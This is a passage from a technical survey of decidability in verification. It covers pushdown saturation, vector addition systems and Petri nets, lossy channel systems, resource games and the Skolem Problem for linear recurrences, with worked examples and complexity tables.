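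The method depends on all clocks running at the same speed. Hybrid automata, in which quantities may change at different rates, generally have no such finite division.

### Stacks and saturation

A pushdown system has finitely many control states and one stack. Each rule depends only on the control state and the top stack symbol, and replaces that symbol with zero, one or two symbols. Carayol and Hague (2014), in *Saturation algorithms for model-checking pushdown systems*, explain that such systems can model recursive programs whose variables each have finitely many possible values. The control state holds the values of the global variables, and the stack records the local variables of each unfinished procedure call.

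In the 1960s, Richard Büchi proved that the stacks a pushdown system can reach from its start form a regular set, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise them by reading each stack once. The proof relies on the fact that the system can read only the top symbol of its stack. If the system is in control state p with A on top, whether it can remove A and arrive in control state q doesn't depend on what lies under A. There are finitely many combinations of p, A and q, so a finite table can record which ones are possible.

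The same fact makes it possible to find all states that can reach a goal. Imagine an agent that works through a stack of crates and sees only the top one. It is either "working" or "finished", and while it is working it follows three rules:

- Red crate on top: throw it away and keep working.
- Blue crate on top: put it away and finish.
- Green crate on top: unpack it, which leaves a red crate on top of a blue one in its place, and keep working.

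The goal is to finish with an empty stack. An ordinary backward search finds a single blue crate, then a red crate on a blue one, then two red crates on a blue one, and so on without end.

Saturation, the method in Bouajjani, Esparza and Maler's *Reachability Analysis of Pushdown Automata*, does stop. It starts with a finite automaton that recognises the goal and has one node for each control state, and sometimes additional nodes. To check a state of the system, the automaton starts at the node for the control state and follows arrows labelled with the stack's symbols from top to bottom. It accepts if it ends at a marked node. In the example, only "finished" is marked and there are no arrows at first, so the automaton accepts only "finished" with an empty stack.

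The method then adds arrows. Suppose a rule replaces A with some symbols and changes the control state from p to q. If the automaton can read those symbols from q and arrive at a node s, the method adds an arrow labelled A from p to s.

1. The red rule leaves nothing in place of the crate and returns to "working", so the method adds a red arrow from "working" to itself. For the blue rule, it adds a blue arrow from "working" to "finished".
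2. The green rule leaves red on top of blue. The automaton can now read red and then blue from "working" and arrive at "finished", so the method adds a green arrow from "working" to "finished".
3. No rule produces another new arrow, so the method stops.

The finished automaton shows that a working agent can reach the goal exactly when its stack has one blue or green crate at the bottom and only red crates above it. The single red loop covers the infinitely many cases that the backward search went through one by one. The method always stops, because it never adds nodes and only finitely many arrows can connect the existing ones. It runs in polynomial time.

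Since the method finds every state that can reach a given regular set, it also decides safety. Recurrence, meaning that some run visits a marked control state infinitely often, is decidable in polynomial time too, although a system whose stack keeps growing may never repeat a state. Bouajjani and colleagues proved that a repeating pattern at the top of the stack is enough. Such a run exists exactly when the system can reach a control state p with a symbol A on top of the stack such that, starting from p with only A on the stack, it can pass through a marked control state and return to p with A on top. These steps don't depend on the symbols below A, so the system can repeat them forever. For example, a procedure that keeps calling itself has this pattern.

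More complicated requirements are harder to check. Deciding whether a goal always remains reachable takes at most polynomial memory. Bouajjani and colleagues proved that checking requirements in linear temporal logic is DEXPTIME-complete, but the time is exponential only in the length of the requirement. For any fixed requirement, it is polynomial in the size of the system.

### Forcing a goal with a stack

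Suppose the environment makes the choice in some control states. To win, the agent must have an answer to every choice, so an arrow in the automaton may lead to several nodes at once. The automaton then accepts a stack only if it accepts the remaining symbols from all of those nodes. The states from which the agent can force the goal still form a regular set, but saturation takes exponential time because there are exponentially many such arrows. Carayol and Hague describe a version of saturation for forcing the system to visit a set of control states infinitely often, which also takes exponential time.

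| Question | Timed automaton | Pushdown system |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system reach a goal? Is it safe? | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial time |
| Does some run return infinitely often? | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial time |
| Can the agent force a goal or stay safe? | Exponential time | Exponential time |

In a pushdown system, the agent can also carry out a winning policy, unlike the agent that had to label all programs safely. Thierry Cachat showed that it can either read the whole stack before each move or track the environment's moves on a stack of its own. The second method needs only constant time per move. Carayol and Hague's *Regular Strategies In Pushdown Reachability Games* shows that a finite automaton can also choose the moves by reading the stack, though it may need exponentially many states. Saturation, a technique the verification tools Moped and WALi already use, produces this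 automaton.

### A second stack

With two stacks, all these questions become undecidable again. The stacks can hold the two halves of a Turing machine's tape, which Minsky's simulation stored in counters, and the system can move the head by moving a symbol from one stack to the other. It can therefore simulate any program. Stacks with only one kind of item are enough if the system can tell when they are empty, because they then work like the warehouse agent's two bins.

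Saturation fails here because removing the top symbol of one stack may depend on the whole content of the other, so no finite table can record which removals are possible. This problem arises in ordinary software when a program runs two threads side by side that share variables and both make recursive calls, since each thread then has its own stack. A single message queue that never loses messages is also enough for undecidability, since the system can read through a stored tape by taking symbols from the front and putting them back at the end. A stack combined with counters that the system can't test for zero is harder to analyse because neither part can simulate a Turing machine by itself.

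## Systems that count: Petri nets and well-ordered states

The warehouse agent can simulate any program only because it can test whether a bin is empty. Without this test, the agent can still add items and remove an item if there is one, but it can't choose its next line based on whether a bin is empty. The instruction "if A is empty, go to line 4, otherwise remove an item from A and go to line 2" becomes a free choice between going to line 4 and removing an item, so the agent may go to line 4 before A is empty. If the doubling program starts with three items in bin A, it can end with any number from 0 to 6 in that bin, instead of exactly 6.

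The new agent is a vector addition system, a model that Richard Karp and Raymond Miller introduced in 1969. Petri nets, an older and equivalent model, are diagrams in which actions move tokens between places. Engineers use both to model workflows, communication protocols and chemical reactions. We can write an action as a list of changes to the bins. For example, (−1, +2) removes one item from the first bin and adds two to the second. The agent can take this action only if the first bin holds an item.

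### More stock never disables an action

One state is at least as large as another if the agent is at the same line and every bin holds at least as many items. A vector addition system is monotonic, meaning that any action possible in one state is also possible in every state at least as large, and its result there is at least as large too. Emptiness tests break this rule because they let an agent at line 1 go to line 4 if bin A is empty, but not if it holds one item.

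By Dickson's lemma, every infinite sequence of states contains a state that is followed by one at least as large. The proof starts with an infinite sequence of whole numbers. If we pick the smallest number, then the smallest of those after it, and so on, the chosen numbers never decrease. In the same way, we can choose infinitely many states from any infinite sequence so that the first bin's stock never falls. From these, we can choose infinitely many in which the second bin's stock never falls either, and continue through all the bins. If the program has several lines, we begin by choosing infinitely many states that are at the same line.

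*The Power of Well-Structured Systems* (Schmitz and Schnoebelen, 2014) explains how much follows from these two facts. It calls a system well-structured if it is monotonic for some order on its states and, as in Dickson's lemma, every infinite sequence of states contains an earlier state that is less than or equal to a later one in that order. Alain Finkel introduced the idea in 1987.

In a well-structured system with finite branching, an algorithm can decide whether every run from a given start ends. Any infinite run contains a state s and a later state t at least as large as s. A finite run that contains such a pair can continue forever, because monotonicity lets the system repeat from t what it did from s. For example, the actions (−1, +2) and (+1, −1) lead from (1, 0) to (0, 2) and then to (1, 1), which is larger than (1, 0), so this system can run forever. One program can search for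 such a pair. If there is none, König's lemma implies that there are only finitely many runs, and a second program can list them all, so one of the two programs must succeed.

Broadcast protocols are also well-structured. They model networks with any number of identical processes, each in one of finitely many locations. A state is given by the number of processes in each location. A process can create another process, exchange a message with one other process, or send a message to all the others. Researchers have used such models to check protocols for computer memory without fixing the number of processors.

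Schmitz and Schnoebelen give a toy protocol that always ends but can take a very long time to do so. Each process of type c can split into two active processes. When a process of type q broadcasts, it disappears and all active processes become c's, so the number of c's can double. When a process of type r broadcasts, it becomes a c and the existing c's become q's, each of which allows another doubling. With one c, one q and three r's at the start, the number of c's can reach 2, then 4, then 16 and finally 65,536. A fourth r would raise the maximum to 2^65,536. For broadcast protocols, an algorithm can decide whether every run from a given start ends, but no algorithm can decide whether this holds for all starts.

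### Searching backwards from harm

The earlier system has actions (−1, +2) and (+1, −1) and starts at (1, 0). We call a state unsafe if the second bin holds at least 3 items. Infinitely many states are reachable, so listing them might never settle whether the system is safe. The backward algorithm starts from the unsafe states instead.

The unsafe states are exactly those at least as large as (0, 3), so this one state describes them all. By monotonicity, if harm is reachable from some state, it is also reachable from every larger one. The set of states that can lead to harm is therefore described by its minimal states. None of these is larger than another, so by Dickson's lemma there are only finitely many.

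The algorithm goes back one step from a minimal state by subtracting the action's changes and replacing any negative number with 0. For example, going back from (1, 1) through (−1, +2) gives (2, −1), which becomes (2, 0). It does this for every minimal state and every action, then deletes any state that is larger than another on the list.

| Round | New states | Minimal states after the round |
|---|---|---|
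| 0 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 3), (1, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 0), (0, 2) | (1, 1), (2, 0), (0, 2) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0, 2), (1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| 5 | none | (1, 0), (0, 1) |

The start (1, 0) is on the final list, so the system is unsafe. One harmful run is (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1), (0, 3). Only the empty warehouse is safe, because every other state has an item in at least one bin.

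The search always stops. A new state is never as large as one found earlier, so an infinite search would contradict Dickson's lemma.

If we replace (−1, +2) with (−1, +1), the list grows to (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0) and then stops. Harm is reachable exactly when the two bins hold at least three items in total, so the start (1, 0) is safe. The states with at most two items form an inductive invariant, which the algorithm finds without a template.

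The method works for any well-structured system in which a program can compute the minimal states one step back. Parosh Abdulla and colleagues published this general form in 1996. According to *Well Behaved Transition Systems* (2016), André Arnold and Michel Latteux had already used the algorithm in 1979, in a less accessible French paper, for vector addition systems with resets. A reset empties a bin in one step whatever it contains, which preserves monotonicity. *Well Behaved Transition Systems* also describes a forward algorithm that works for some orders in which states can shrink forever, where the backward method may never stop.

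Richard Lipton proved in 1976 that deciding whether a bin in an ordinary vector addition system can ever hold at least a given number of items takes exponential memory in the worst case. Charles Rackoff proved soon afterwards that exponential memory is always enough.

### Reaching an exact state

The backward algorithm can't handle a goal such as "exactly three items in bin B and none in bin A", because a larger state may not meet the goal. Such goals arise when a process must finish with nothing left over. Researchers first asked in the late 1960s whether an algorithm can decide exact reachability in vector addition systems. George Sacerdote and Richard Tenney published a partial proof, Ernst Mayr completed it in 1981, and Rao Kosaraju simplified it the following year. Their algorithm breaks the system into simpler parts until each part either meets a condition that guarantees a run or is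 shown to have none.

A much simpler algorithm follows from a theorem by Leroux (2010), in *The General Vector Addition System Reachability Problem by Presburger Inductive Invariants*. The theorem is that if a target is unreachable, then some inductive invariant described in Presburger arithmetic contains the start but not the target. Presburger arithmetic is a language for whole numbers that has addition, comparison, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is", but no multiplication of variables.

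Presburger arithmetic is decidable, so an algorithm can check whether a set described in it is an inductive invariant. Running two searches in parallel therefore decides exact reachability for Petri nets. One search goes through all finite runs looking for one that reaches the target, and the other goes through all Presburger descriptions looking for an invariant that excludes the target. One of them must succeed. In general infinite-state systems, the first search still succeeds whenever the target is reachable, but the second can fail when it is unreachable.

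Bizière, Leroux and Sutre (2026), in *A Forward-Only Construction of Semilinear Inductive Invariants for VAS*, give a small example with one bin, the actions +5 and +6, the start 0 and the target 14. An invariant that excludes 14 must also exclude 8 and 9, because one step leads from them to 14. For the same reason, it must exclude 2, 3 and 4, which lead to 8 or 9. The remaining whole numbers form an inductive invariant, so 14 is unreachable. This invariant contains 7, which is also unreachable, but an invariant may include unreachable numbers as long as it excludes the target.

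Presburger arithmetic can't always describe the set of reachable states. John Hopcroft and Jean-Jacques Pansiot found an example with two lines and three bins, A, B and C. The agent can move items from A to B at one line and exchange each item in B for two in A at the other. Every return to the first line adds an item to C. If A starts with one item and the other bins are empty, then A and B together hold at most 2^n items after n returns. Presburger arithmetic can't express powers of 2, so any invariant written in it must include some unreachable states, and which ones it can include depends on the target.

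Leroux later constructed the invariant by growing two sets, S from the start and T from the target, so that no run ever leads from S to T. Results about the geometry of vector addition systems provide a Presburger set that contains everything reachable from S and not much more. All states outside this set can be added to T. Similarly, states that certainly cannot reach T can be added to S. Eventually the two sets together contain every state. No step can then leave S, because it would lead into T, so S is the required invariant.

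Reaching an exact goal becomes undecidable if the system has resets. An agent without emptiness tests can imitate one that has them by resetting a bin wherever the original finds it empty. The reset changes nothing if the bin is empty, but otherwise its items vanish. To detect such losses, the agent begins by putting the same number of items into two extra bins, C and D, choosing a number large enough for the whole calculation. Every item that it adds to A or B comes from C, and every item that it removes goes back to C. When the imitated program halts, the agent returns all remaining items to C and then removes items from C and D in pairs. It can finish with every bin empty only if nothing has vanished. An algorithm for exact reachability would therefore decide the halting problem, although the backward algorithm can still decide whether such a system reaches "at least three items".

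### The cost of an exact answer

Deciding exact reachability can take an extraordinarily long time. To describe how long, let F1(n) be 2n, F2(n) be 2^n and F3(n) be a power tower of n 2s. Each later function applies the previous one n times, starting from 1. One version of Ackermann's function maps n to Fn(n). Its first three values are 2, 4 and 16, and the fourth is a power tower of 65,536 2s.

Exact reachability is Ackermann-complete. Leroux and Sylvain Schmitz proved in 2019 that an algorithm can decide it in time that grows at most about as fast as the Ackermann function. In 2021 Leroux, and independently Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski, proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. A finished run or invariant is much easier to check than to find, but even the smallest one may be enormous. Asking for "at least three items" instead of "exactly three"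 makes the problem much easier, and an algorithm then needs only exponential memory.

Deciding reachability takes far less computation if the number of bins is small and fixed. *Reachability in Five-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems Is PSPACE-Complete* (Chen, Fu and Fu, October 2026) compared agents that follow numbered lines with agents that may take any action whenever the stock allows it. The difference matters because an agent without lines needs up to three extra bins to keep track of a line number.

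| Bins | Agent with numbered lines | Agent without lines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | PSPACE-complete | Exact cost unknown |
| 3 | At most exponential memory | PSPACE-complete |
| 4 | At most F4 | PSPACE-complete |
| 5 | At most F5 | PSPACE-complete |
| 6 | At most F6 | At most F3 |

For five bins without lines, Chen and colleagues proved that if the target is reachable, some run reaches it in a number of steps polynomial in the sizes of the numbers in the input. An algorithm can guess this run step by step, storing only the current state and the number of steps so far. With six bins, the reachable set may no longer be describable in Presburger arithmetic, and nobody knows whether the problem's actual complexity is close to F3.

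### Always still can, with counters

The "always still can" question is Π2-complete for general infinite-state systems. For vector addition systems, it is known as the home-space problem. David de Frutos Escrig and Colette Johnen solved some cases in 1989, and *On the Home-Space Problem for Petri Nets and its Ackermannian Complexity* (Jančar and Leroux, 2022) proved that the problem is decidable for every goal set definable in Presburger arithmetic. Like exact reachability, it is Ackermann-complete.

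Their algorithm computes a core of states that can't reach the goal. Every other state that can't reach the goal can reach the core. The goal therefore always remains reachable exactly when the system can never enter the core, and deciding that is a reachability question.

When the goal is a single state b, the core is the set of hopeless states from which no run leads to a smaller total number of items. Every hopeless state can reach one of these, because the total can't fall forever. If no run from a state lowers the total and the state has more items than b, it is hopeless. Only finitely many states have at most as many items as b, and the algorithm for exact reachability can check these one at a time. By monotonicity, if some run from a state lowers the total, the same is true of every larger state. A finite list of minimal states therefore describes where reduction is possible.

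Suppose a bin has two actions, +4 and −2, and the goal is to empty it. An even stock can always be reduced to 0, but an odd stock can't go below 1, so the core contains only the number 1. A bin that starts with four items can always be emptied because its stock stays even. A bin that starts with three reaches the core if it loses two items.

Both answers have certificates that can be checked without any further search for runs. For "yes", Jančar and Leroux use an inductive invariant and a list of action sequences. From any state in the invariant, repeating each sequence a suitable number of times leads to the goal. In the example, the invariant is the set of even numbers and the list contains only −2. For "no", they use a run to some state and an inductive invariant that contains this state but no goal state. The run from 3 to 1 and the set of odd numbers are enough here.

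The question becomes undecidable if the goal set consists of all states that a second vector addition system can reach. An algorithm that could decide "always still can" for such goals could also decide whether every state reachable in one system is reachable in another, which Michael Rabin proved undecidable. Jančar and Leroux's method requires the same actions to lead from the start to a state and from that state to the goal.

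### Stacks, branches and fractions

A model of a program that uses both recursion and shared resources needs a stack as well as counters. For two decades researchers could decide reachability only for special cases of this combination. Guttenberg, Keskin and Meyer (2026) solved the general case in *PVASS Reachability is Decidable*.

The older algorithms for counters look for one loop that raises all the counters and another that lowers them, and the two loops can be unrelated. In recursive programs, the two loops are linked. For example, suppose a procedure adds an item, may call itself, and removes an item after the call returns. The number of items can become arbitrarily large during the calls, but it always ends where it began. Guttenberg and colleagues therefore distinguish counters that can grow without limit during the calls from counters that can end with arbitrarily large values.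 The bound on their algorithm's running time grows even faster than Ackermann's function, and other researchers have conjectured that no algorithm can do better.

In a branching vector addition system, an action can also add two or more reachable states together. For example, if the system can reach (1, 0) and (0, 2), it can combine them into (1, 2). A complete history is then a tree of states instead of a sequence. The model arose separately in linguistics, in the analysis of cryptographic protocols and in linear logic, where a proof must use each assumption exactly once unless it is marked as reusable.

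Reachability for branching vector addition systems had been open for more than thirty years. In July 2026, Bizière, Leroux and Sutre proved in *Solving the Reachability Problem for Branching Vector Addition Systems* that every unreachable state again has a Presburger inductive invariant that excludes it, so two searches decide reachability here too. Their theorem also makes provability decidable in an important fragment of linear logic. Leroux's construction with the sets S and T didn't carry over, because reaching the target may require several starting states at once, so there is no suitable set of states from which the target is reachable. The new proof builds the invariant forwards from the start. The same three researchers had tried a forward construction on ordinary vector addition systems a month earlier.

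Reachability stays decidable even with some emptiness tests, for example if the agent may test bin A alone or bins A and B together, but never B alone. It is still an open question whether reachability is decidable for unordered data nets, in which each token carries a value that the system can compare with others only for equality.

Allowing fractions makes counters much easier to analyse. In *General Decidability Results for Systems with Continuous Counters*, Balasubramanian, Hague and colleagues (2025) studied systems that may carry out any fraction of an action, so that half of (−1, +2) changes the stock by (−1/2, +1). Every ordinary run is also possible in the fractional system, so if the fractional system can't reach harm, neither can the original. The original may still be safe when the fractional system isn't. They report that a tool based on this idea proved 94 out of 115 Petri nets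 in a benchmark set safe, and that requiring whole numbers added only two more. They also proved that adding fractional counters to almost any kind of system with decidable reachability keeps reachability decidable, whereas adding ordinary counters often doesn't.

### Queues that lose messages

A message queue that never loses messages is enough to simulate any program, but many questions become decidable if messages may disappear from the queue at any time. *Verifying Programs with Unreliable Channels* (Abdulla and Jonsson, 1996) gave algorithms for reachability and safety in systems of finite-state processes that communicate through such lossy queues. The model fits protocols that must cope with an unreliable network.

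These systems are well-structured if we call one queue larger than another when deleting messages from the first can produce the second. For example, "cacb" is larger than "ab". Higman's lemma does for this order what Dickson's lemma does for counters. The systems are monotonic because a larger queue can lose its extra messages and then behave like the smaller one. The backward algorithm therefore decides whether such a system can reach a given line of its program.

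"Always still can" is also decidable. If the system can reach a state from which a line is unreachable, it can then lose all its messages, and the line will still be unreachable. So it is enough to check the finitely many states with empty queues.

Recurrence is different. Bertrand and Schnoebelen list it among the undecidable questions for lossy queues, although reachability, safety and "must reach" are all decidable. One way to prove this uses a queue as the tape of a Turing machine M:

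1. The system fills the queue with any number n of blank tape cells.
2. It simulates M on these cells by passing them through the queue again and again.
3. If M halts, the agent visits the dock, turns all the cells blank again and returns to step 2.

After step 1 the queue can lose cells but never gain any. A run that visits the dock infinitely often can therefore lose cells only finitely many times. From some point on every simulation is correct, so M halts. Conversely, if M halts, the system can begin with enough cells, lose none and visit the dock infinitely often. A recurrent run exists exactly when M halts, so no algorithm can decide whether one exists.

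The order on queues still makes recurrence easier than it is in general. If some run visits the dock infinitely often, then at two of those visits the later queue is at least as large as the earlier one in this order. Finding such a pair proves that recurrence is possible, because the system can lose the extra messages and repeat the steps between the two visits. Recurrence in some run is therefore semi-decidable for lossy queues, whereas it is Σ1-1-complete for general infinite-state systems.

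In a vector addition system, an algorithm can decide whether such a pair of visits exists. It builds a larger system with two copies of every bin. Both copies change together until a visit to the dock, then one stays fixed while the other continues to a later visit. The system can then remove items from both copies in pairs, and it can empty the fixed copy this way only if the later stock is at least as large. Comparing the stocks is therefore an exact reachability question. Lossy queues can't keep a reliable copy for this comparison.

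*On computing fixpoints in well-structured regular model checking* gives an example with lossy queues where an algorithm can decide whether all runs from a given state must reach a goal, but no algorithm can compute a description of all the states for which this is true.

*Verifying nondeterministic probabilistic channel systems against ω-regular linear-time properties* studies systems that lose messages at random while a policy makes the remaining choices. An algorithm can decide whether some policy returns to given lines infinitely often with probability 1. If the probability only has to be above 0, the question is undecidable, because policies may use unlimited memory and need not be computable. Restricting policies to finite memory makes the question decidable.

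### An opponent that checks the bins

Forcing a goal is undecidable even for vector addition systems, because an opponent can enforce the emptiness tests that these systems lack. Suppose the agent simulates the original warehouse program. At each test, it announces whether the bin is empty. If it announces "not empty", it must remove an item. If it announces "empty", the opponent may remove an item if there is one, which ends the game in an error state. The agent can therefore guarantee reaching the dock only by always announcing truthfully, so it can force the goal exactly when the original program halts.

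Each action in this game is still monotone, but a larger stock no longer always helps the agent, because it also gives the opponent more actions. The set of states from which the agent can force the goal therefore cannot always be described by its minimal states.

Bulling and Farwer, in *On the (Un-)Decidability of Model Checking Resource-Bounded Agents*, apply this construction to agents whose actions consume and produce resources such as fuel or money. In most of the settings they consider, if actions can produce resources, no algorithm can decide what a group of agents can achieve with a given supply, and two kinds of resource are enough to make the problem undecidable.

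The question can be undecidable for a single agent too if it refers to actions that the agent could have taken but didn't. Suppose we ask whether some run reaches the goal without passing through a state in which the agent could have moved to an error state. If that move removes one item from bin A, it is impossible exactly when the bin is empty, so the question introduces a test for emptiness that the system itself lacks.

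Bulling and Farwer left open some cases in which the question doesn't refer to such untaken actions. In one, agents choose each action from the current state alone. In another, agents remember everything that has happened, and only the group's own resources are limited. Bulling and Farwer proved that the question is undecidable for these agents with a memory if only infinite runs count.

All these questions are decidable if actions only consume resources, or if agents discard everything above a fixed limit, because the resources can then take only finitely many values. This covers a robot with a battery of fixed capacity, even if it can recharge, but not an agent that can save unlimited money.

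## Linear and continuous systems

A vector addition system changes by fixed amounts at each step, whereas the change in a linear system depends on its current state, a list of d numbers. Each step multiplies this list by the same d-by-d matrix A, so a start x leads to Ax, then A²x and so on. This single run is called the orbit of x. The system has no branching, tests or program lines.

How hard it is to decide whether a system reaches a target depends on the target's shape. Bacik and Varonka (2026), in *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem*, credit Ravindran Kannan and Richard Lipton with an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether an orbit reaches a single point. In d dimensions, reaching a point means satisfying d equations at the same step. Suppose A doubles the first number and triples the second, so (1, 1) becomes (2^n, 3^n) after n steps. The point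 (8, 81) is unreachable because 8 requires n = 3 and 81 requires n = 4.

A hyperplane, such as a line in the plane or a plane in space, is defined by only one linear equation. Nobody knows if an algorithm can always decide whether an orbit reaches a hyperplane.

### The Skolem Problem

In a linear recurrence sequence of order k, each term is a fixed linear combination of the k terms before it. The Fibonacci numbers have order 2. The Skolem Problem asks whether a given sequence contains a 0. It is equivalent to the hyperplane question, because the values of a linear expression along an orbit form such a sequence.

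Ouaknine (2026), in *The Skolem Problem*, gives the example of a loop with three variables that start at u = 1, v = 2 and w = 3. As long as u isn't 0, each step replaces u with 5u − 2v + 5w, v with 10u + 3v − 14w, and w with 3v − 10w. The successive values of u are 1, 16, 12, 34, 128, −34, 792, −406 and so on. They satisfy the recurrence

u_(n+3) = −2u_(n+2) + 3u_(n+1) + 10u_n.

The values grow, but their signs keep changing, so it isn't obvious that u never hits 0. We can prove that it doesn't by looking at remainders on division by 5. Since 10u_n is a multiple of 5, each term's remainder depends only on the remainders of the two terms before it. The remainders are 1, 1, 2, 4, 3, 1, 2, 4, 3, ..., and the block 1, 2, 4, 3 repeats forever. No term is divisible by 5, so none is 0 and the loop never ends.

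The Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem shows that the positions of the zeros in any linear recurrence sequence form a finite set together with finitely many arithmetic progressions. An algorithm can find the progressions, and can therefore decide whether there are infinitely many zeros, but no one knows how to compute the finite set. Deciding whether the orbit reaches the target set at all is thus harder here than deciding whether it does so infinitely often, which is the reverse of the situation for general infinite-state systems.

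The nth term is a sum of nth powers, possibly multiplied by polynomials in n. Ouaknine's example uses powers of 2, −2 + i and −2 − i, which are called the roots of the sequence. The two complex roots are dominant, meaning they have the largest absolute value, √5. A term can be 0 only if their powers almost cancel and the small remainder offsets the contribution of 2^n. Theorems that Alan Baker proved in the 1960s limit how closely the powers can cancel, which gives a bound on n.

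Arguments of this kind decide the Skolem Problem for sequences with at most three dominant roots and for all sequences of order up to 4. *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences* (Bacik, 2025) settled the last cases of order 4, in which the terms may be complex numbers. The problem is open for order 5 and above. Ouaknine quotes Terence Tao, who in 2007 called this "faintly outrageous".

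The Skolem Problem is open, whereas the halting problem is known to be undecidable. No one has found an algorithm for the Skolem Problem or proved that none exists. The strongest lower bound that *Higher Kloosterman sums in finite semi-simple algebras* (2026) reports is NP-hardness, and many decidable problems are at least that hard. Reducing the Skolem Problem to another question therefore shows that an algorithm for that question would also solve the Skolem Problem, but it doesn't prove the question undecidable.

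One such question is whether every term of a sequence is positive, known as the Positivity Problem. This is a safety question about whether an orbit stays on one side of a hyperplane. A linear recurrence sequence of whole numbers avoids 0 exactly when the squares of its terms are all positive, and those squares also form a linear recurrence sequence, so the Skolem Problem reduces to the Positivity Problem. *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) notes this reduction and still describes the Skolem Problem as open in November 2026.

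### Algorithms that depend on conjectures

*Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2026) proposes an algorithm for all whole-number sequences. The algorithm depends on the assumption that the gap between a "good" prime p and the next good prime is never more than about a constant times (ln p)². A prime is good if it doesn't divide certain numbers computed from small recurrences, and almost all primes are good. Under the Cramér–Granville conjecture, the same bound holds for the gaps between all primes.

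Let H be the largest absolute value among a sequence's order, coefficients and initial terms. An algorithm can split any sequence into finitely many parts, each of which is either all zeros or has only finitely many zeros. If the assumption holds and H is above some constant, a part with only finitely many zeros has none from position e^(e^(10 H ln H)) onwards, so checking the earlier terms shows whether it has any. Only finitely many sequences have H at or below that constant, so some finite table contains the answers for them.

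The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a term far beyond this bound is 0. This term has position n = P + m, where P is a good prime slightly below n. By Fermat's little theorem, a^P and a leave the same remainder on division by P for every integer a. A generalisation of this implies that P divides a certain number, which depends only on m and on which of finitely many possible rearrangements of the roots applies. Because P is good, this number is 0, and a known theorem limits for how many values of m this can happen. So there can be only a few good primes just below n, but the assumption implies that there are many.

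The algorithm is impractical. In Ouaknine's loop H is 16, and the bound, if it applies, has about 10^192 digits. The assumption also looks far from being proved. Harald Cramér showed that the Riemann hypothesis limits the gap after a prime p to about √p · ln p. That limit has held unconditionally since Levent Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the hypothesis in November 2026. But it is far larger than (ln p)², and it applies to all primes instead of only the good ones.

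A different approach generalises the argument with remainders. Bacik (2026), in *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences*, explains how two conjectures together would make the Skolem Problem decidable for simple sequences, which have no repeated roots:

- The Skolem Conjecture states that if a simple sequence, continued in both directions, never hits 0, then some whole number m divides none of its terms. If continuing it backwards produces fractions, m must have no factor in common with their denominators.
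- The p-adic Schanuel conjecture concerns exponentials in number systems where two numbers are close if a high power of a prime p divides their difference. The algorithm needs it to separate zeros at positive positions from zeros at negative ones.

One search looks for a 0 and another for a suitable m. Each m is easy to check because the remainders eventually repeat. The algorithm relies on the conjectures only to guarantee that it stops, so any answer it gives is correct even if the conjectures are false. The algorithm that relies on an assumption about prime gaps could give a wrong answer if that assumption were false.

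Bacik also shows that powers of a single prime aren't always enough. The sequence (1 + 2^n)(1 + (−4)^n) is never 0, but every power of an odd prime divides some term. However, 35, a product of two primes, divides no term, because 5 divides a term only if n is even and 7 only if n is odd.

Some new results don't rely on any conjecture. Bacik and Varonka considered targets that require several equations to hold at once. Reaching a four-dimensional target in five dimensions is the open Skolem Problem of order 5. But reaching a four-dimensional target is decidable if the orbit uses six dimensions, meaning that finitely many smaller subspaces can't contain it. Reaching the target then requires two sequences to be 0 at the same step. Every linear combination of them must also be 0 at that step, so the algorithm can choose a combination that existing methods can handle.

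### Loops from every starting point

Deciding whether a loop ends from every starting point can be easier than deciding whether it ends from a given one. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (Ben-Amram, Genaim and Ouaknine, 2025) surveys loops that repeat one linear update, possibly with added constants, while some linear inequalities hold. Ashish Tiwari proved in 2004 that an algorithm can decide whether such a loop ends from every real starting point. Mark Braverman proved the same for fractions in 2006, and Mehran Hosseini, Joël Ouaknine and James Worrell for whole numbers in 2019.

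These are three separate questions because the answer can depend on the type of number. Consider the loop that replaces x with −2x + 1 as long as x is at least 0. Each step doubles the distance between x and 1/3 and moves x to the other side of 1/3. Every starting value except 1/3 therefore eventually leads to a negative number, so the loop ends for all whole numbers but runs forever from 1/3. Braverman gave a similar loop with two variables that ends for every pair of fractions but not for every pair of real numbers.

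One method solves all three problems by computing a convex set that contains every start from which the loop runs forever. The loop may still end from some starts in this set, but it has an endless run over the chosen type of number exactly when the set contains a point of that type. The method therefore doesn't need to determine whether the loop ends from each individual start, which could require solving the Skolem Problem.

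The result depends on linear conditions. Xia and Zhang (2009) proved in *Termination of Linear Programs with Nonlinear Constraints* that termination from all whole-number starts is undecidable when the conditions are polynomial. A short proof uses the undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem. Consider a loop that leaves its variables unchanged and continues while a given polynomial in them equals 0. It runs forever from some start exactly when the polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

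### Small changes that make reachability undecidable

If the system can choose between several matrices at each step, reaching an exact point becomes undecidable, as *Porous Invariants* (2021) reports. *On the Decidability of Reachability in Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2018) proves the same for a linear system that an agent controls by adding a vector at each step, when the permitted vectors form a finite union of points, lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts. It also shows that with a union of only two such sets, the problem is at least as hard as the Skolem Problem.

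More demanding questions can be undecidable even for a single linear map. *Multiple Reachability in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Karimov, Kelmendi and colleagues, 2024) shows this for linear maps in ten dimensions. No algorithm can decide whether some orbit starting in a set defined by polynomial inequalities meets a given hyperplane at least nine times.

Bell (2026), in *An undecidable problem in dynamics*, started one fixed quadratic map from a whole set of points and asked whether any of them ever enters a given target. The construction builds on an example by Jungin Lee and GyeongHyeon Nam. In its simplest form, the state consists of three numbers t, x and y. Each step adds 1 to t and then multiplies y by x − t. The starting points have t = 0 and y = x, for every possible x. After n steps,

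y = x(x − 1)(x − 2) ... (x − n).

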